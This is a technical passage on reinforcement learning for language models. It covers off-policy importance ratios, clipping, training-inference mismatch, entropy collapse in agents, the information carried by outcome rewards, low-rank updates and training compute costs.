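Importance ratios can correct for this mismatch. If $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the response and $\pi$ the policy in training, the ratio for the whole response is a product over its tokens:

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If an old copy of the model answers "17 + 25 =" with 42 in 60% of cases and the current model does so in 72%, each 42 from the old copy gets a weight of 1.2. These weights make the gradient estimate correct on average.

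Unequal weights waste samples, however. For $N$ responses with weights $w_i$, the effective share of the sample is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{N \sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective share is 100% if all weights are equal. Two responses with weights of 9 and 1 have an effective share of 61%, so they are equivalent to about 1.2 equally weighted responses.

Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently, following a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. In a large sample, the effective share is then about $e^{-\sigma^2 T}$. With $\sigma$ = 0.01, which means that the two policies typically differ by 1% on a token's probability, each token multiplies the share by 0.9999:

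| Tokens per response | Effective share | Responses needed to match 100 from the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 111 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 272 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 2.2 million |

So the exact correction works for short answers but becomes useless for long agent episodes, where a few responses with large ratios can dominate the average, as Han and Hu warn. Real errors aren't fully independent, and if they tend to go in the same direction, the product moves away from 1 even faster.

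### Giving up exactness

The usual workaround is to weight each token by its own ratio, which gives the gradient of a surrogate objective instead of the true one. This ratio corrects for how likely the token is after its prefix, but not for how often the older policy reached that prefix. Han and Hu point out that a successful update of the surrogate guarantees an improvement only over the policy that generated the text. If rounding has made that policy worse than the one in training, an update can improve on the generating policy and still make the policy in training worse.

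Most systems also limit the ratios. With a limit of 3, a ratio of 5 becomes 3 under truncation and 0 under masking. Both methods reduce the noise but give too little weight to text that the current policy favours much more than the older one did.

PPO's clipping works differently. With $r_t$ for the token's ratio and $\hat A_t$ for its estimated advantage, training maximises

$$\min\big(r_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)$$

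where "clip" moves any ratio outside the range to its nearest end. With $\epsilon$ = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. This limits how far one batch can move the policy. It doesn't limit every large weight, because a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 10 still counts in full.

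Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a 2025 method, gives the whole response one ratio again but takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, as *HISPO* (2026) describes:

$$s(y) = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big)^{1/T}$$

If every token has a ratio of 1.01, this mean is 1.01 however long the response is. GSPO clips the mean, so it keeps or drops each response as a whole. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that the shared ratio hides differences between tokens, and that the method often needs tight clipping limits, which can slow learning.

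The root also removes most of the correction. In the example with independent errors, the logarithm of a 10,000-token response's geometric mean has a standard deviation of only 0.0001, so every weight is almost exactly 1. GSPO's benefit must then come from clipping, and an experiment supports this. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with a version of GSPO and with a copy that kept the clipping but left out the weights, and the learning curves mostly overlapped.

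### A drift that feeds itself

Ordinary fine-tuning on another model's text is stable, even though it involves a far larger mismatch than rounding does. To find out what makes reinforcement learning different, Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-1.7B on the Countdown number task. They created a mismatch of known size by slightly altering the weights of the copy that wrote the responses. They varied the rewards and whether this copy followed the model's updates or stayed fixed.

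With a fixed copy of the model, training was stable only if correct answers earned 1 and wrong ones 0. Negative rewards can push the probability of a stored response towards zero without limit. When the copy was updated along with the model, the order reversed, with rewards of 1 and 0 the least stable and rewards centred on the group average the most stable.

The explanation starts from the direction $g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which makes a token more likely. After any given prefix, the expected update splits into two parts:

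$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\, g_t] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\; \mathbb{E}_\mu[g_t] + \mathrm{Cov}_\mu(R,\, g_t)$$

The covariance measures how the choice of token varies with the reward. The product before it, which Marek and Ryabinin call drift, depends on the rewards only through their average. If $\mu$ and $\pi$ are the same, the average direction is zero, so the drift is also zero. If they differ and the average reward is positive, the drift moves the model towards the copy that generated the text.

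Suppose every response earns a reward of 1, so the rewards favour no token over another. The training program gives "4" a probability of 0.80, but rounding makes the inference program give it 0.78. Drift moves the training program's probability towards 0.78. The inference program then loads the new weights and, with the same rounding error, gives 0.76. If each round closes the gap, the training program's probability falls to 0.60 after ten rounds. If the inference program had kept its original weights, the probability would have stopped falling at 0.78.

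Group-centred rewards reduce the drift but don't remove it. They average zero over a prompt's responses, but drift arises at each prefix, and the rewards still average above zero after prefixes that usually lead to success. An exact critic would cancel the drift by subtracting each prefix's value from the reward. Marek and Ryabinin instead subtract the average direction, which they can calculate because it is a sum over the vocabulary. They call this score centering because $g_t$ is known as the "score" in statistics. Storing the 128 most likely tokens at each position is enough, and 32 worked just as well in their tests.

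They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics while rounding the writing copy's weights more and more coarsely. With mild rounding, training was stable for 800 steps without correction, and corrections did not help. With coarser rounding, score centering outperformed truncated ratios by a growing margin. Natural mismatches were usually too small to reveal differences between the best methods within a few hours of computing, which is consistent with an error that builds up over many updates.

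### When a group average adds bias

The averages that make gradients less noisy can also cause problems when ratios are truncated, masked or clipped. Han and Hu (October 2026) work out when this happens. The weighted directions average to zero when the ratios are exact, but once the ratios are limited, the average is generally no longer zero.

With one ratio per response, the remainder has the same average for every response to a prompt. Group-centred rewards add up to zero, so it cancels. With one ratio per token, the remainder depends on the prefix, and responses contain different prefixes. If $\bar g(h_t)$ is the average weighted direction after prefix $h_t$, a group-mean baseline adds the bias

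$$\mathrm{Cov}_\mu\Big(R,\ \sum_{t} \bar g(h_t)\Big)$$

to the surrogate gradient with limited ratios. The bias disappears if the ratios are exact or if training also uses score centering. Many common systems combine group averages with limited token ratios, so the result concerns ordinary practice. It is purely theoretical, though, and doesn't tell us how large the bias is in a real run.

### Numerical precision or the size of the updates?

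If rounding errors start the instability, finer rounding should prevent it. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two 16-bit number formats. BF16, the usual format, covers a huge range of sizes, but the next number after 1 is 1.0078. In FP16 it is 1.00098, so the steps are eight times finer. If the standard deviation of the log-ratios also shrank eightfold, the effective share at 100,000 tokens would rise from 0.005% to 86%.

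In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve 20% to 80% of the time, so a sound method should bring its accuracy on them close to 100%. With BF16, GRPO collapsed after reaching 73% in one software framework and 84% in another. Truncating the token ratios delayed the collapse and raised the peaks to 82% and 88%. Masking by the ratio of the whole response prevented the collapse, but accuracy rose slowly and stopped at 95%. With FP16, a plain policy gradient reached 99%, and the choice of method made little difference.

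To separate the two programs' contributions, Qi and colleagues kept BF16 for training and made only the inference program more precise. Training ran longer before collapsing, and with 32-bit inference it didn't collapse at all, but generating the responses took almost three times as long. Training with FP16 was also more stable on models with 14 and 30 billion parameters.

*Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a contrary result. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a single update per batch, which rules out staleness as the cause. Accuracy collapsed around step 300, just as the mismatch between the two programs began to grow, and switching to FP16 led to a similar collapse. Of the ratio corrections they tried, only truncated token ratios prevented the collapse, although that method had failed for Qi and colleagues.

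Reducing the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch small, so the mismatch depends on the weights that training produces as well as on the number format. Training on a quarter of the problems didn't make the collapse happen sooner, so overuse of the same problems probably wasn't the cause. The average response had grown from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000 or more around step 100. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gradient error from a mismatch grows at most with the square of the response length, so tripling the length raises this upper limit ninefold.

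Their remedy is to start halving the learning rate repeatedly some time after this jump in length. Each halving also halves the expected progress per step, but it cuts the harm from noise to a quarter. On the 4-billion-parameter model, where the jump came near step 110, halving the rate every 204 steps prevented the collapse, while doing so every 250 steps only delayed it. The remedy also worked on an 8-billion-parameter model and with FP16. The timing rule comes from only these two models.

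The findings are compatible if precision determines the initial size of the mismatch and update size determines whether it grows. The drift experiments suggest a feedback loop of this kind. But the studies used different models and settings, so this doesn't explain why the same ratio correction worked in one study and failed in the other.

### Advantages also go out of date

Correcting a token's ratio leaves its advantage unchanged, and that advantage depends on what the older policy wrote after the token. Suppose the older policy followed "17 + 25 = 4" with the correct "2" 90% of the time, and the current policy does so 98% of the time. The Q-value of "4" estimated from the old responses is then about 0.90, but its Q-value under the current policy is 0.98. Hu and colleagues call this advantage staleness.

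If the correct ratio is $\rho$ and the correct advantage is $A$, and their estimates are off by $\Delta$ and $e$, the error in the product is

$$(\rho + \Delta)(A + e) - \rho A = \Delta A + \rho e + \Delta e$$

For example, a ratio of 1.5 and an advantage of 0.2 should give a product of 0.30. If truncation lowers the ratio to 1.2 and staleness raises the advantage to 0.3, the product is 0.36. Correcting only the ratio would raise the product to 0.45, which is further from 0.30. The two corrections therefore can't be tuned separately.

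COPC masks tokens whose ratios lie outside a range. It also uses clipped ratios to weight the changes in a critic's predictions from which it calculates advantages. Accuracy in percent, averaged over five maths benchmarks and seven search benchmarks, was:

| Method | Maths with tools, Qwen3-4B | Search, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous PPO | 43.6 | 37.4 |
| COPC without the advantage correction | 48.1 | 40.8 |
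| COPC | 50.3 | 44.6 |

On the search task, most of the other asynchronous methods collapsed late in training, and COPC declined sharply without its advantage correction but not with it. On the 2025 AIME problems, COPC's final accuracy was about the same whether responses were 8 or 64 updates old. It kept almost all the speed of asynchronous training, taking only about 1% longer per step than PPO.

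Tests at different correction strengths confirmed that the corrections interact. Loosening the advantage correction improved accuracy when the token mask was strict but reduced it when the mask was loose.

### How a policy stops trying alternatives

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions in a state:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Entropy is zero if the policy always takes the same action. Reinforcement learning normally lowers entropy because mistakes become rarer, but it can also remove good alternatives.

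Suppose a model can choose between three methods for a problem. A and B always work, and C always fails. The model has one adjustable logit for each, and the policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to the method's probability times its advantage. If A starts at 50% and B at 10%, both have an advantage of +0.4, but A's logit rises five times as fast. Following the exact gradient in small steps gives:

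| Success rate | A (works) | B (works) | C (fails) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.94 |
| 96% | 91% | 5% | 4% | 0.37 |
| 99.4% | 97% | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.15 |

B loses three quarters of its probability even though it never fails. If training had removed only the mistakes, A would have ended at 83% and B at 17%, with an entropy of 0.45. Sampling makes B's decline harder to reverse. At 2.4%, B is missing from 68% of groups of 16 responses, and training can't reward B in a group where it doesn't appear. If a later problem needs B, the model will rarely try it.

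For a small change $\Delta z_a$ in each logit, the change in entropy is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_\pi\big(\log \pi(a \mid s),\ \Delta z_a\big)$$

So entropy falls when the logits that rise belong mostly to actions that were already likely, and it rises when training favours unlikely ones.

Clipping adds to the imbalance. With the usual limit of 1.2 on the ratio of new to old probability, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before it stops contributing to the update. A token at 0.9 never reaches the limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28, so after ten batches of maximum growth the rare token would reach about 0.12 instead of 0.06. Other remedies include an entropy bonus, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a smaller learning rate, which preserved more entropy in experiments by Zhang and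 colleagues.

### Collapse in agents

When agents are trained to act over several turns, a loss of variety in their responses can end in collapse. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters on three simple tasks: a choice between two slot machines, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and FrozenLake, a game of crossing an icy grid. Performance improved at first, but most runs later collapsed. In the slot-machine task, early responses reasoned in varied ways about which machine to choose, but later ones repeated the same phrases. Wang and colleagues call this an Echo Trap, since the model keeps training on its own repetitions. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned to shop on a simulated website didn't collapse, perhaps because it succeeded often from the start.

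Warning signs usually came before the drop in reward. With PPO on FrozenLake, the spread of rewards within a group fell sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90, when the gradient also spiked. On the slot machines, the spread reached its minimum around step 70, the reward peaked at step 120, and the gradient spiked at step 170. Recovery was unlikely after such a spike. Entropy was harder to interpret, because it declined steadily in a successful run and rose or fluctuated in some failing ones.

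Training only on the prompts with the most varied rewards made training more stable. On FrozenLake, keeping 75% of the data postponed the collapse from step 100 to 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. Raising the upper clipping limit and removing the drift penalty also extended stable training. Old data did harm here too, since agents that used each batch for one update learned faster than those that reused it for five or ten.

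High entropy doesn't guarantee that a model is considering the problem in front of it. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found agents whose reasoning varied from one attempt to the next but hardly depended on the prompt, which they call template collapse. If $X$ is the prompt and $Z$ the reasoning, total variety splits into

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

Entropy measures usually track $H(Z \mid X)$, which is how much the reasoning $Z$ varies for a single prompt $X$. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt. To estimate it, the researchers calculate how probable each piece of reasoning would be after every prompt in the batch, and check whether it is most probable after the prompt that produced it. With 64 prompts, random guessing would identify the right prompt 1.6% of the time.

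In their runs, mutual information fell well before performance did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best measure of mutual information correlated with success at +0.39, while the entropy measures correlated at between −0.11 and −0.14. Since 0.39 is still modest, the mutual information measure can give a warning but can't reliably predict whether a run will succeed.

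Training likely becomes unstable when the task gradient is weak relative to the entropy bonus and the drift penalty. This happens when all responses to a prompt earn nearly the same reward. The task gradient shrinks, but the bonus and the penalty stay as strong as before, and their effect is the same whatever the prompt says. Measured gradients matched this account. It also explains why stronger bonuses and penalties changed entropy without making the reasoning depend more on the prompt, and why too much entropy led to collapse.

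Dropping prompts with little variation in reward removes those updates. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, this raised the best success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9% and the average over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. The average gains were 5.5 percentage points for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 4.1 for one with 7 billion. But with GRPO on FrozenLake, filtering lowered the success rate by 3 points. The benefit also disappeared when the ice became so slippery that the differences in reward came mostly from luck.

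### Why did Atari agents cope better with old data?

DQN could learn from stored games played by much older versions of itself, partly because Q-learning's target doesn't depend on which policy chose the action or how that policy would have continued. Because the rules of the game stay the same, an old transition remains a valid example of them. A policy gradient, by contrast, is an average over the current policy's behaviour, which changes with every update. One-step Q-learning also needs no product of ratios over thousands of tokens.

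This account fits the planning experiments in which Q-learning worked about equally well with paths from the starting model. It explains why old text needs a correction, but not why differences as small as rounding errors can ruin a run. Drift explains that, and Marek and Ryabinin's experiments support it.

A more speculative explanation is that biased updates do more damage to a pretrained model than to an agent that learns a game from nothing. Such an agent gets little information from each episode, so noise is its main problem, and reusing old data helps even if it adds some bias. A pretrained model's weights already result from an enormous amount of training, so repeated updates in a slightly wrong direction may undo more learning than the reused data can add.

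This is a conjecture, and some evidence counts against its simplest form. Fine-tuning on another model's solutions starts from the same pretrained weights and has a much larger mismatch, yet it is stable. COPC also tolerated responses that were 64 updates old. So pretrained weights don't make a model fragile under every kind of mismatch. A direct test would apply the same policy-gradient method, with the same artificial mismatch, to a pretrained network and a randomly initialised one on a task simple enough for both to learn.

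## How much does each training episode teach, and what does it cost?

In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens and receive a single reward of 0 or 1, whereas in pretraining the text supplies a correct next token at every position. Some researchers conclude that learning from outcomes wastes most of its computation, while others reply that its few signals are unusually valuable.

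### What a pass or a fail is worth

One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If a response succeeds with probability $p$, finding out whether it did provides on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 at $p$ = 0.5. For the prompt "17 + 25 =", which the model in the earlier example gets right 72% of the time, it is 0.86. At $p$ = 0.01 it is only 0.08. A success would then provide 6.6 bits, but it happens once in 100 attempts, and each expected failure provides just 0.0145.

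Showing the model the correct answer provides $\log_2(1/p)$ bits every time, if only one answer is correct:

| Chance of success | Bits from a pass or fail | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 38,000 | 0.0004 | 15.2 |

The pass-or-fail result is more informative only if the model succeeds more than half the time. A model with random weights would spend most of its training near the bottom of the table, which is one more reason to start from a base model with good coverage.

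### One bit per episode

John Schulman, the lead author of PPO, derived a limit for policy gradients in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). The update from one response is its credit $A$ times the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. This direction depends on the model and the text it wrote, but not on how the text is scored. Anything the update contains about the unknown reward function $R$ must therefore come through $A$:

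$$I(\text{update};\, R) \le H(A) \le \log_2 K$$

Here $I$ is mutual information and $K$ is the number of values the credit can take. With two possible values, the limit is one bit, no matter how many parameters the model has. If the model never succeeds, the credit never varies and the limit is zero.

Even millions of episodes provide little information at this rate. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a 2025 model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, for a total of 5,324,800 episodes. At one bit each, they provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes. If the model had succeeded only 1% of the time throughout, the limit would have been about 430,000 bits. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that ordinary training text contains around one bit per token, so a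 few dozen novels contain as much information as the whole run could provide.

The limit applies to policy gradients with one score at the end of each episode, not to reinforcement learning in general. An agent's search results and error messages contain far more than one bit of information, but a policy gradient doesn't train the model to predict them. A method that did could learn more from the same episode.

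### Bits per token

The philosopher Toby Ord compares the information with the amount of text a model has to process. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) gives these estimates:

| Training | Tokens per signal | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, at the start | 1 | at most 16 |
| Pretraining, most of the time | 1 | about 3 |
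| Long reasoning | over 10,000 | under 0.0001 |
| Long agent tasks | about 1 million | under 0.000001 |

The figure for reasoning is based on DeepSeek-R1, which used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and 23,000 in its May 2025 version. The figure for agents is a guess. METR, an evaluation organisation, allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read, and o3 completed half of the tasks that take people an hour and a half.

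To check the estimate of 3 bits, Ord assumes that GPT-4 has about 10<sup>12</sup> parameters and learned from 10<sup>13</sup> tokens. At roughly 30 bits of storage per parameter, this gives 3 bits per token. But Thinking Machines Lab cites experiments in which networks could hold only about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, which would mean 0.2 bits per token for GPT-4. Even this lower figure is 2,000 times the limit for long reasoning.

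Ord suspects that the shortage of information makes models narrower. Pretraining improves thousands of skills that developers didn't target, while reinforcement learning may mainly improve performance on the tasks they choose. The uneven transfer that Cheng and colleagues measured fits this idea, but it also depended on the model, so it could have other causes.

### Few bits, well aimed

Reinforcement learning can work quickly. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on competition maths, and its accuracy on test problems rose from 64.0% to 85.5% within 500 training steps.

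Such gains are possible if the model needs only a little information to use abilities it already has. Suppose it can approach a type of problem in 1,024 ways, and only one works. Identifying that one takes 10 bits. If the model tries all of them equally often, each attempt provides about 0.011 bits, so it needs at least about 900 attempts. If it already uses the right approach a quarter of the time, it needs only 2 more bits and each attempt provides 0.81 bits, so a few attempts could be enough. A good base model therefore needs fewer bits and gets more of them from each attempt.

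Most of the bits in pretraining have little to do with any particular task. Many reflect which of several suitable words an author happened to choose. Ord accepts this, and gives the exact wording of a hasty discussion-board comment as an example of information with little value.

Counting tokens can also overstate how much a model learns when it wrote the text itself. Suppose it writes 16 responses and then trains on those that passed. Every token in those responses is a training target, but the model produced them all, so the only new information about the task is which responses passed. This is REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1, so the same limit of one bit per response applies.

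Both sides agree on most of this, including that a pass or fail provides at most one bit and that outcomes teach a weak model very little. "Efficient" and "wasteful" often refer to different quantities. A method can need few steps and still process a very large amount of text for each bit it receives. Cheng and colleagues trained their models for only 200 steps, but each step used 8,192 new responses, for a total of about 1.6 million.

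The disagreement is about what the bit counts predict. If most bits in pretraining are irrelevant to the task, pretraining can offer a million times as much information as reinforcement learning and needn't be close to a million times as useful. But a model can't learn a large body of new knowledge from a few bits, however relevant they are. To test Ord's prediction about narrowness, researchers would have to use equal amounts of computation for pretraining and reinforcement learning, then compare the results on many tasks that neither had targeted.

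Developers can also use rewards that carry more than one bit. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 provides at most 3.3 bits, while 1,024 tokens of written feedback could provide 17,600. The second figure assumes that all 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely at every position. At 3 bits per token, the feedback would provide about 3,000 bits. Some of the feedback may also be wrong or irrelevant. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method that scores each step without a separate reward model, by measuring how probable the correct answer is after that step.

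### How small can an update be?

If training provides so little information, it shouldn't take billions of adjustable numbers to store it. Researchers can test this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $N$ rows and $N$ columns,

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. The number $r$ is called the rank. With $N$ = 4,096, full training adjusts 16.8 million numbers in this matrix, while LoRA with rank 1 adjusts 8,192. Every row of the correction is then a multiple of one and the same row.

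Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on school problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH, trying a range of learning rates for each rank. At its best learning rate, rank 1 matched full training to within the noise. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each, so at one bit per response it could provide at most 320,000 bits, whereas a rank-1 correction to this model contains 3 million numbers. On a larger set of harder problems, Qwen3-8B-Base learned at almost the same pace with every rank tested and with full training. But in supervised training on large datasets, low ranks fell behind, as one would expect if they had run out of capacity.

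Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA:

$$W' = W + U \Sigma \Big( \sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i \Big) V^\top$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the main directions of the original weights, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many layers can share. Thirteen of these numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

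With these 13 numbers, reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K, and with 120 numbers to 95%. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% and 84%, respectively. Morris and colleagues attribute the gap to what the model has to store under each kind of training. In reinforcement learning, the features that matter correlate with high rewards over many sampled responses, while the effects of irrelevant ones cancel out. A written solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to learn the wording along with the method.

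The size of the improvement on GSM8K is uncertain. The paper's text gives the untrained model 76%, but a table with results from another study gives it 88.2%. The harder tests leave more room for improvement. These are average accuracies in percent over six maths benchmarks, with the number of trained values in brackets:

| Model | Untrained | Smallest update | Small update | Large update | All weights |
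|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (16) | 45.0 (252) | 46.9 (129,024) | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (13) | 53.2 (196) | 54.6 (100,352) | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 43.7 (196) | 52.8 (392) | 55.0 (100,352) | 59.5 |

Training 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the full improvement in the larger Instruct model, but training 16 produced less than a third in the smaller one. These shares are approximate because the results for the untrained and fully trained models come from the other study.

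Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the necessary knowledge and that the update mostly changes its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would have left it less to learn.

In other experiments, very small updates weren't enough. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It averaged 40.5% both before and after training with rank 1 LoRA, while rank 16 reached 43.9% and full training 44.9%. The model already wrote long solutions, so a change of style could hardly help it. But the researchers used the same learning rate for every rank, and when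 they varied the rate for LoRA, they tried only lower ones. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works best with a rate about ten times that of full training, so a higher rate might have narrowed the gap.

Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained Qwen3-8B on difficult maths problems. Accuracy was 79.3% with rank 1 and 77.3% with full training, but this difference means little because full training varied so much between runs (73.2% ± 7.6 over three). At rank 128, accuracy fell to 4.7%. Thinking Machines Lab had seen no such collapse with the same base model and rank, so the training settings must be at least partly responsible. Capacity that training doesn't need can therefore do harm under some settings.

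### Why billions of parameters need not mean billions of unknowns

The policy gradient has one component for every parameter, but the components aren't separate pieces of information about the task. Suppose a million parameters affect a model's success only through their sum. All million components of the gradient are then equal, so estimating it requires estimating only one number.

Real networks are less extreme, but rewards enter the gradient estimate only through one credit per response, which limits how much they can determine in any batch. A batch of 2,048 responses has 2,048 credits, however many parameters the model has.

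Many errors in the estimate are also harmless. Suppose the true gradient is $g$, the estimate is unbiased with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the learning rate is $\eta$. The expected gain in reward from one small update is roughly

$$\eta\, \lVert g \rVert^2 - \frac{\eta^2}{2} \left( g^\top H g + \mathrm{tr}(H \Sigma) \right)$$

where $H$ measures how sharply the reward curves downwards in each direction. The last term, $\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)$, adds up the noise over all directions, weighted by this curvature. If a change has no effect on the model's behaviour, such as adding the same number to every logit, noise in that direction costs nothing. The harm therefore depends on how many directions matter to the reward, which can be far fewer than the number of parameters.

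Wei, Zhu and colleagues found signs of this in ordinary training, where all the weights could change. They saved the model after each of the 500 steps and kept only the main direction in which each weight matrix had moved. This preserved nearly all the improvement. The distance moved along that direction also grew almost linearly, so they could predict later weights from early ones. After observing 15% of the steps for Qwen3-4B-Base, they extended this trend and got 85.6% on MATH, against 85.5% for the full run. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they observed 20% of the steps and got 87.4%, against 88.5%. Using five or ten directions instead of one didn't help, which suggests the others were mostly noise.

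This suggests that later episodes in these runs mostly repeated what earlier ones had already taught. It doesn't mean that training had to find only one number per matrix, because the direction itself contains as many numbers as the matrix, often millions, and training had to find them from noisy gradients. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) adds that some of what training stores may be of no use elsewhere. When the researchers periodically removed certain components of the update, reward on the training problems fell, but test results on many datasets stayed about the same.

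The experiments on small updates measure how much a model has to store, not how many episodes it needs. Morris and colleagues trained only 13 parameters on GSM8K but sampled 90,000 responses (four for each of 7,500 problems, in each of three passes). Their method also takes its update directions from the pretrained weights, so pretraining had already determined part of the update.

Almost all of these tests used mathematics and models with at most 8 billion parameters. On a collection of logic puzzles, Kazakov and Javat got 11.8% with LoRA at rank 8 and 19.1% with full training. Each result comes from a single run, but the gap is a reason not to assume that tiny updates would be enough for a model that has to learn programming, research and office work at once.

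### Why writing costs more than reading

The bit counts don't include the time per token, which differs between the two kinds of training because a model can read text much faster than it can write it. All the tokens are available in advance when the model reads, so the processor can load each weight from memory once and use it for thousands of tokens. In writing, each token depends on the one before, so the processor has to go through all the weights again for every new token.

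Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters occupies 16 gigabytes, and a processor can load 3 trillion bytes and perform 1,000 trillion operations per second. Loading the weights takes about 5.3 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds. If the model writes only one response at a time, the processor spends more than 99% of its time waiting for memory.

Writing hundreds of responses at once spreads the time spent loading the weights over all of them. But at every step, the processor also needs each response's own stored data, the intermediate results for its earlier tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, this comes to about 131 kilobytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for a response of 10,000 tokens. Twelve such responses have as much data to load as the weights, so sharing the weights among more responses saves less and less time.

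The difference in arithmetic alone is much smaller. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. Pretraining only trains on tokens, so it needs about 6, while reinforcement learning also writes them and needs about 8. Most of the extra cost comes from idle processors. Thinking Machines Lab calculates that LoRA cuts the training operations by about a third, but it doesn't reduce the operations for writing, so the total falls only from 8 to 6.

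### What laboratories spend

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, only 3.75% of the computation used for pretraining. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor. By that ratio, pretraining took about 2.7 million GPU-hours, during which the base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

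Reinforcement learning provided at most 53 bits of information per GPU-hour over its 5.3 million episodes. Pretraining processed about 5.5 million tokens per GPU-hour. At 3 bits per token, that is 17 million bits, roughly 300,000 times as many.

The amount of computation used for reinforcement learning rose quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar jump from Grok-3 to Grok-4. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and leading laboratories rarely publish such figures for newer ones.

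### Predicting a run from its beginning

At these prices, developers want to know early whether a method will keep improving. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters that learned mathematics. They describe the success rate $R_C$ after an amount of computation $C$ with an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

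$R_0$ is the success rate at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. The model has made half of the possible gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$. $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises. With $B = 1$, the model has made 75% of the gain at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 90% at nine times.

The researchers combined the choices that had worked best into a procedure called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the unstable beginning, and it closely predicted the results for the rest of the run. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000.

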